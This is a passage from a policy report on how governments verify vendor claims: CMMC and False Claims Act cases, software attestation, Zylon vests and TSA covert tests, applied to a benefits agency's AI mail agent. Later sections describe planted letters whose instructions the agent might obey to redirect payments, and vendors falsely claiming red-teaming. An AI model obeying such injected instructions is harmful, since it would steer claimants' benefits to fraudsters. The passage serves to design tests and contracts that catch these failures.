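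The program's accreditation body, The Cyber AB, defended outside certification as "the converse of bureaucracy" because private firms carry it out. The Cyber AB has an interest in keeping the system, but it also supported removing duplicate documents and inconsistent interpretations of the rules.

Some contractors may seek certificates anyway because their customers want them. A prime contractor that is responsible for its suppliers' security has a reason to want more than the suppliers' own declarations. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports on a survey by Redspin, which does CMMC assessments. Only 10.6% of subcontractors said their prime contractors had paused the requirement, and another 76.6% had heard nothing from their prime contractors about the pause. However, Redspin benefits from continued demand for assessments, and companies interested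 in certification may have been more likely to answer.

### How a false declaration becomes a debt

With certification suspended, the main threat to a dishonest contractor is the False Claims Act, a law against cheating the government out of money. It can turn a missing security control into a large debt as follows:

1. The contract requires the company to meet a security standard.
2. The company knows that it does not. The law also counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge, so an executive cannot escape by leaving the consultant's report unread.
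3. The company sends the government an invoice anyway. The government treats the invoice as a false claim, because it asks for full payment for work that did not meet the contract's terms.
4. Someone reports it. A private citizen, often an employee, can sue on the government's behalf and share in the money recovered. The Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join the case.
5. The government or the whistleblower has to prove the claim, including that the breach was important enough to affect the decision to pay.
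6. A company that loses normally owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. One that settles usually pays less.

Recent settlements show the range of conduct and amounts:

| Company | Year | Payment | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | 2026 | $13 million | Dozens of missing controls, missing security plans and no valid score |
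| Illumina | 2025 | $9.8 million | Gene-sequencing systems whose software had security vulnerabilities |
| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | Missing controls and an email host that it had not vetted |
| Honeywell Aerospace | 2026 | $2.04 million | One network that fell short of SP 800-171 for more than three years |

The ILC payment is the largest so far in a cybersecurity case of this kind, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026). The settlement describes half of it as restitution. The companies did not admit liability. Their parent company said it had resolved the issues before settling, according to Starks's *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (2026). MORSECORP, by contrast, admitted the main facts, including its two scores.

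The government did not allege that anyone had hacked ILC, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). An advantage of suing over the declaration is that the government can act before a weakness causes harm. If an AI vendor lied about its red-teaming, the government could likewise sue before anyone hijacked the benefits agency's mail agent.

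The law depends heavily on insiders. ILC's former security director brought that case and will receive $2.35 million. The whistleblower against MORSECORP received $851,000, and a former Honeywell employee will receive $375,823, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026). Each share is between 18% and 19% of the settlement, enough to make an employee seriously consider reporting. Arnold & Porter counts 17 cybersecurity settlements since the Justice Department began its initiative in 2021, 11 of them in cases that whistleblowers started.

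Seventeen settlements in about five years is a small number for an industry with tens of thousands of contractors that hold controlled information. The count is a poor guide to how many declarations are false, because nobody has publicly checked a random sample of them. The cases are also slow. The allegations against ILC went back to January 2018, so attackers would have had years to exploit the gaps before the company paid. Few companies have fought such cases, so courts have had little chance to decide when a missing control amounts to fraud.

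The settlements could also discourage companies from hiring consultants. The government used warnings from ILC's own consultants as evidence that the company knew about its gaps, and MORSECORP's admission rests on a consultant's score. The rule on deliberate ignorance reduces this risk, but proving why a company did not look for gaps is harder than producing a report that it ignored.

Companies that disclose their own violations can fare better. Aero Turbine and its private equity owner did so, and the government gave them credit for cooperating in a $1.75 million settlement, according to the Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*.

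### The declaration for software makers

The second program was a response to the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers slipped malicious code into an update of the company's network software. SolarWinds unknowingly sent the update to its customers, including federal agencies. In Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), President Biden directed NIST to describe secure software development practices and OMB to require agencies to buy software only from companies that followed them.

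OMB chose self-attestation in memo M-22-18 (2022), which told agencies to obtain a signed statement from the producer that it followed the required security practices before using new software. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published a common form in March 2024 so that a company could give every agency the same statement. The company's chief executive, or someone with authority to bind the company, had to sign it. A producer could instead submit an assessment by one of FedRAMP's accredited assessors. A producer that did not follow one of the practices could say so and give the agency a plan to address the gap.

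The form covered how a company built its software more than what the software did. A signatory declared, among other things, that it kept its development systems separate and protected, tracked where its code came from, and checked for vulnerabilities. An assessor can easily check some of these statements, such as whether programmers must use multi-factor authentication to log in. It is harder to verify that a company made a "good-faith effort" to keep its source code supply trustworthy, which the form also required, because a company could make such an effort and still ship compromised code.

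CISA collected the forms, but nobody routinely checked whether they were true. In January 2025, President Biden ordered officials to prepare contract rules under which vendors would also submit supporting evidence and CISA would verify a sample. President Trump canceled those instructions in June, before the rules took effect.

On January 23, 2026, OMB withdrew the requirement itself in memo M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. OMB called the process unproven and burdensome, and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It also said that using a single form kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their own risks and did not address insecure hardware. Agencies may still ask for the common form, but they no longer have to.

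OMB had a good point. An attestation that nobody checks may change a company's paperwork without changing its code, and a weather office does not need the same assurance as an agency that pays pensions. But OMB did not show that the form had failed. The last deadline for collecting attestations, in September 2024, had passed only 16 months earlier, leaving little time to measure any effect on security, and the planned checks that might have revealed whether the statements were accurate never began.

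The withdrawal may also shift the burden instead of removing it. If 20 agencies write their own questionnaires, a vendor that once signed one form will have to answer 20. A small agency without security specialists may ask vendors nothing. A better reform would have kept the common form, cut its vague statements and checked a sample of the rest. The Defense Department did something closer to this when it suspended outside certification but kept the declaration and some government inspections.

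### When a declaration is worth having

A declaration can be useful to an agency if it is specific and checkable, and if lying would leave the vendor worse off than telling the truth. The two programs met these conditions unevenly. MORSECORP's score was specific, and the consultant could recalculate it. Vendors risked prosecution for false statements on the software form, but a claim of "good-faith effort" would have been hard to disprove.

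The third condition is partly arithmetic. Suppose that a vendor could save $300,000 by skipping a red-team exercise and claiming to have done it. If the lie would cost it $3 million when discovered, then on money alone the lie pays unless the chance of discovery is above 10%:

$300,000 ÷ $3,000,000 = 10%

Most executives have other reasons to be honest, and a scandal could cost far more than the settlement. But the calculation shows why agencies should check some declarations themselves. If the agency asked a random 15% of vendors for their test logs, and those logs always exposed false claims, lying would no longer be profitable.

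A declaration works best for facts that the vendor knows and the agency could verify later, such as which version the vendor tested. It works poorly for judgments, such as whether a product is "secure" or its testers were skilled, so an agency should get any such judgment from an outside party.

#### One sentence about red-teaming

Suppose the vendor of the benefits agency's mail agent offers to sign this declaration: "We have extensively red-teamed our AI system in line with industry best practice." The declaration doesn't specify the version tested, who tested it or how much testing was done, so it would be almost impossible to prove false.

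The agency could ask the vendor to sign a different statement: "Between November 2 and 20, 2026, [testing firm] attacked version 4.2 of the mail agent, as configured for the agency, in the 100 scenarios in Annex A. It succeeded in the seven listed in Annex B and made at least 300 attempts in each of the others."

| Part of the sentence | How the agency could check it |
|---|---|
| The dates and the testing firm | Ask the firm to confirm them |
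| Version 4.2, as configured for the agency | Compare the settings in the test record with those of the system in use |
| At least 300 attempts at each unbroken scenario | Count the failed attempts in the logs, which should number at least 27,900 |
| Seven broken scenarios | Repeat a sample of attacks, including some that the vendor says failed |

The words "at least" matter because a vendor that promised "up to 300 attempts" could make three and still be telling the truth. The contract also has to require the vendor to keep the logs and give the agency access to them, because the agency cannot count the attempts if the vendor has deleted the records.

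The agency should avoid a statement that the vendor "knows of no serious flaws" unless the vendor also states what testing it did. Without that requirement, a company that never looked for flaws could sign honestly, while one that tested thoroughly might have to refuse. Requiring the vendor to describe its testing means it has to test before it can sign.

The MORSECORP case suggests that vendors should also have a duty to correct the statement. If a vendor discovers in January that its testers attacked version 4.1 by mistake, it should have to tell the agency within, say, ten days. The duty should also cover new facts, such as a later attack that succeeds in one of the 93 scenarios the system had survived.

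To make a false statement costly for a vendor, the agency should say in the solicitation that it will rely on the statement when choosing and paying a vendor, and then do so. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a label in a contract does not settle whether a requirement matters, and that if the government knows of a breach and still pays in full, this is strong evidence that the requirement does not matter. An agency that learned of a skipped test and kept paying every invoice could therefore weaken a later case against the vendor.

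A small firm that builds the mail agent on a large developer's model may sign a declaration that repeats the developer's account of its own safety tests. A supplier that causes another company to submit a false claim can be liable under the False Claims Act. Swiss Automation, which machined parts for defense contractors, paid $421,234 to settle such allegations, according to the Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*. A developer that knowingly gave the small firm a false test report for a federal sale might face a similar claim, even if it had no contract with the agency. The small firm should therefore get the developer's statement in writing, with the same details about versions, attempts and results.

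Even a true sentence would not show how varied or skillful the attempts were. The agency should have an independent specialist judge this from a sample of the logs before letting the agent open real mail.

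## Tests of body armor and airport screening equipment

Even a truthful declaration about the mail agent would describe a test that ended before any caseworker used the system. Police vests and airport scanners also have to pass tests before agencies buy them, but officials later tested both in service and found serious failures.

### The standard for police vests

The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the Justice Department's research arm, writes the standard for the bullet-resistant vests that American police wear. Manufacturers submit models voluntarily, NIJ-approved laboratories shoot at samples, and NIJ lists the models that pass. In late 2023, the list for the standard then in use had more than 400 models (National Institute of Justice, 2023).

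A vest model that loses its active listing also loses eligibility for federal vest grants, according to CJTTEC, the center that runs the testing program. Police departments could still buy it with other funds, but the grants give manufacturers a strong reason to meet a voluntary standard.

In the early 2000s, a laboratory would wet a vest panel, mount it on clay and fire three shots with each of two types of bullet. The vest failed if a bullet went through or if the impact pushed the clay in by more than 44 millimeters. A blow that deep can injure the wearer even if the vest stops the bullet. The National Institute of Justice credits armor that met its standards with saving at least 3,000 officers, although the laboratories tested only new vests.

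### The Zylon vests

Zylon is a fiber with greater tensile strength than Kevlar, and manufacturers used it in more than 260 vest models that met the standard. In summer 2003, a bullet went through the front of a fairly new Zylon vest and seriously injured a police officer in Forest Hills, Pennsylvania. The National Institute of Justice's *Third Status Report to the Attorney General on Body Armor Safety Initiative* (2005) describes this as the first reported case in which a compliant vest appeared to let through a bullet it was designed to stop.

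Investigators artificially aged vests of the same type and shot at them, but no bullet got through. They then tested 103 Zylon vests of various models that police had actually worn:

| Result | Vests chosen as worst cases | Broader group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 28 | 75 | 103 |
| At least one of six bullets went through | 12 (43%) | 48 (64%) | 60 (58%) |
| No bullet went through, but the clay dent was too deep | 14 (50%) | 25 (33%) | 39 (38%) |
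| Met every requirement for new armor | 2 (7%) | 2 (3%) | 4 (4%) |

Neither age nor appearance predicted which vests would fail, so a police chief could not have identified the dangerous ones by inspecting them. Bullets went through 35 of the 53 vests less than five years old (66%) and eight of the 12 known to be older (67%). They also went through six of the ten vests with only light to moderate wear.

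The 58% failure rate (60 of 103 vests) is not a reliable estimate for all Zylon vests, of which police may have had more than 240,000. The worst-case vests were not a random sample, and laboratories tested them dry but tested the others wet. NIJ had hoped to test nearly 500 vests in the broader group but could not get that many, partly because manufacturers had begun buying vests back. Still, 60 failures are far too many to dismiss as a few defective products.

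NIJ's early research suggested that moisture and light broke chemical bonds in Zylon fiber. Many vest covers kept out liquid water but let water vapor through. Zylon's manufacturer had reported by 2001 that heat, humidity and light weakened the fiber, but the standard did not require anyone to test for this. A laboratory could therefore follow the standard fully and still approve a vest that would fail within its warranty period.

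### Changes to the vest program

In 2005, NIJ stopped publishing lists of models that had met only the old requirements. A manufacturer now had to either show that a model would keep stopping bullets throughout its warranty period or have a company officer certify that the company had objective evidence of this and would provide it on demand. NIJ planned to check some of these certifications, which made them stronger than the unchecked software attestations that agencies later collected.

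The Justice Department also set aside $33.6 million to replace Zylon vests, according to American City & County's *DOJ Allots $33.6 Million To Replace Zylon Vests*. In the meantime, NIJ urged officers to keep wearing the vests they had, because weakened armor was better than none. If a benefits agency's mail agent fails a test, the agency has a safer option, because caseworkers can go back to reading the mail themselves.

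Under the next full standard, laboratories shot at both new vests and "conditioned" ones, which they had first worn down artificially. For one protection level, the first type of bullet was fired at 448 meters per second for new vests but only 430 for conditioned ones, according to the retailer Bulletproof Zone's *NIJ Standard 0101.07*. Because a bullet's energy rises with the square of its speed, the conditioned vests faced about 8% less energy. The current standard, published in 2023, uses the same speed for both.

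NIJ also added follow-up inspection and testing of models in production, which can reveal whether a manufacturer has begun using worse materials. NIJ published the first list under the current standard on June 23, 2026, but follow-up testing of those vests is delayed, and CJTTEC does not expect it to start before 2027. Until then, buyers have to rely mainly on the original test.

Conditioning vests, or artificially aging them, before shooting them is a better test than shooting only new vests, but only if the conditioning imitates real wear. In the Forest Hills investigation, artificially aged vests stopped every bullet, while most of the used Zylon vests later failed. Shooting a vest ruins it, so a police department cannot test the vests its officers will wear. It could test a sample of retired vests each year, although in 2005 NIJ knew of no accepted method for evaluating used armor.

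### Certification of airport scanners

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, screens passengers and bags at about 440 airports. It sets a detection standard for each type of machine, which states what the machine must find, how often it must find it and how often it may raise a false alarm. The standards are classified. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes how a machine reaches an airport:

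1. TSA turns the standard into requirements for manufacturers.
2. A government laboratory tests a manufacturer's machine under controlled conditions and checks whether it detects each category of explosive often enough. TSA uses the results to certify the machine.
3. A TSA facility tests other qualities, such as reliability and ease of maintenance.
4. TSA tries the machine at selected airports.
5. If the machine passes, it joins the qualified products that TSA can buy.

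Manufacturers know what they have to build, so secrecy causes less trouble here than a classified AI benchmark would in a civilian purchase. But the process is slow. TSA took two to seven years to implement the standards that GAO reviewed. In June 2019, it was updating only 62% of its X-ray machines of one type, because one of the two manufacturers had not yet passed certification.

Since 2013, TSA has encouraged manufacturers to have an independent tester check their screening machines before TSA does. According to GAO's *TSA Acquisitions*, TSA did not know whether this made its own process faster.

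### The covert tests of 2015

Certification covers the screening machine but not the staff who operate it. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general tests the whole checkpoint by sending people posing as passengers to try to carry mock weapons and explosives through it.

In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got through airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, citing officials briefed on the results (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, 2015). Government officials confirmed the figures to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA administrator reassigned after screeners fail security tests* (2015). Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson did not confirm them because the results were classified (GBH, *Head of TSA reassigned after tests reveal security failures*, 2015), so the failure count,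 though credible, is not official.

If the 70 attempts were independent and equally difficult, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 1% to 12%. This interval applies only to these testers, and checkpoints might catch terrorists at a different rate. John Pistole, a former head of TSA, told Congress in 2013 that the testers were like "super terrorists" because they knew exactly how screening worked, though a real attacker might need to succeed only once.

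In one test, a metal detector sounded an alarm, and a screener then searched the tester by hand but missed the fake bomb taped to his back. A laboratory test of the metal detector would have counted the alarm as a success. The Washington Times (2015) reported in September that the inspector general had tested eight airports and blamed the failures on a mix of technology, human error and TSA procedures.

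Johnson replaced TSA's acting head and ordered the agency to retrain its officers and retest screening equipment across the country, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Changes at TSA following Homeland Security airport probe*. A special team drew up 22 major corrective actions, 21 of which were still open a year later. Roth, then the inspector general, was nonetheless satisfied with TSA's response and told the Senate that the agency was honestly assessing its weaknesses for the first time in memory (Roth 2016, *Frustrated Travelers*).

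### Machines that no longer met the standard

The covert tests also led the department to check individual machines. In 2015 and 2016, it sent a sample of explosives detectors and bottled-liquid scanners from airports back to the government laboratory. Some no longer met the requirements for detection, false alarms or both. One explosives detector found explosives much less often than it should have.

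TSA blamed the detectors' faults on poor maintenance. John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, had found that TSA did not properly oversee maintenance contracts worth about $1.2 billion and therefore could not be sure that contractors did the routine work. Retraining screeners would not have fixed the detectors, so the department needed the laboratory results as well as the covert tests to know what to repair.

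GAO concluded in 2019 that TSA still did not make sure that installed machines met their detection requirements. Screeners calibrated the machines regularly, but calibration showed only that the machines were minimally functional. For example, a screener might run a kit of objects with different densities through a baggage scanner and check that they appeared correctly on the screen. The scanner could pass this check even if it had become worse at detecting explosives.

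In 2020, TSA adopted a policy of reviewing each screening technology after installation, and it now plans these reviews every two to three years. Because it cannot safely bring live explosives into an airport and its larger machines are hard to move to a laboratory, it measures parts of the detection process, such as image quality. According to the updated page for GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), TSA said in February 2026 that it had carried out such tests on body scanners and had a test plan for its newer 3D baggage scanners. GAO had not yet seen the results and considered its recommendation only partly addressed, more than six years after making it.

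The original contracts can also omit security requirements. TSA had not treated the servers that connect its screening machines as computer equipment, so it did not ensure that the contracts included computer security requirements. Roth reported that some of the servers ran unsupported operating systems, and TSA had to disconnect them from the network. An agency could make the same mistake by buying the mail agent as office equipment and leaving out the security clauses.

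### A warning that TSA could not read

A machine can also become inadequate because its operator starts using it differently. On July 8, 2025, the Department of Homeland Security began letting passengers keep their shoes on during screening, saying that new technology and other layers of security would keep them safe. The inspector general's covert testers then found that the scanners could not screen shoes effectively, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026).

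The department classified a key finding as Top Secret and allowed only 13 people to see it, none of them TSA leaders, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, told Congress under oath that TSA had carried out all the report's recommendations. In March 2026, the inspector general wrote that he had received no evidence of this. Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded in April that TSA reverse the policy.

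Officials had good reason to keep the details from the public, since publishing them could help an attacker, but the people who could have fixed the problem needed to see them. An AI testing clause should therefore name the officials and vendor staff who must receive a serious finding, even if nobody else may read it.

### Testing the mail agent in service

A certificate does not show how a product will perform after months of use, and a covert test may not show why an operation failed. The benefits agency would need three types of test for its mail agent:

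| Test | What the agency would do | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | Attack a full copy of the agent before purchase | Later changes, and caseworkers who approve too quickly |
| Retest of the installed system | Rerun the attacks on a copy of the version now in use | How caseworkers behave when nobody has warned them |
| Covert test | Send planted letters from invented applicants through the normal mail | Rare failures, and sometimes the cause of a failure |

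Suppose that a fraudster's letter succeeds only if the agent follows the planted instruction and a caseworker then approves the new bank account. The chance of success is

P(theft) = P(agent obeys) × P(caseworker approves, given that the agent obeyed)

If the agent obeys 10% of the letters and caseworkers approve 20% of the resulting changes, 2% of the letters succeed. After months of good drafts, the caseworkers might become less careful and approve 90%. The success rate would then rise to 9% with no change in the agent's laboratory score, so only a test that includes the caseworkers could detect the increase.

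But a covert test has to be fairly large to detect rare failures. If 2% of letters succeed, an agency that sends 50 has about a 36% chance of seeing no thefts. The agency should therefore record what happens at each step, because the agent would obey about five of the 50 letters on average, even if the caseworkers stopped every theft.

A covert test on a live payment system also needs safeguards. The agency should use bank accounts it controls, and an official who knows about the test should be able to stop it. The agency should not discipline individual caseworkers for missing a planted letter, because they might then hide mistakes in real cases.

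### Software that changes every week

An AI vendor that updated its product weekly would make roughly 100 to 150 changes within TSA's two-to-three-year review interval, even though a model file does not wear out like a vest. TSA's slow certification process would also be a poor fit, because the vendor might have stopped offering a version by the time it passed.

Threats to AI systems also change faster than threats to body armor. NIJ can ask a manufacturer to prove that a vest will stop a certain bullet for five years, because the bullet will stay the same. An AI vendor cannot promise that its system will resist attacks that nobody has invented yet.

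In other ways, software is easier to test. The agency can attack a copy of the mail agent without damaging the one in use, and it can rerun its stored attacks after every update. Repeating tests this way would be impossible with vests and impractical with thousands of airport scanners.

Caseworkers' habits probably change more slowly than the software, so the agency could run covert tests perhaps twice a year and whenever it changes how caseworkers check the agent's work.
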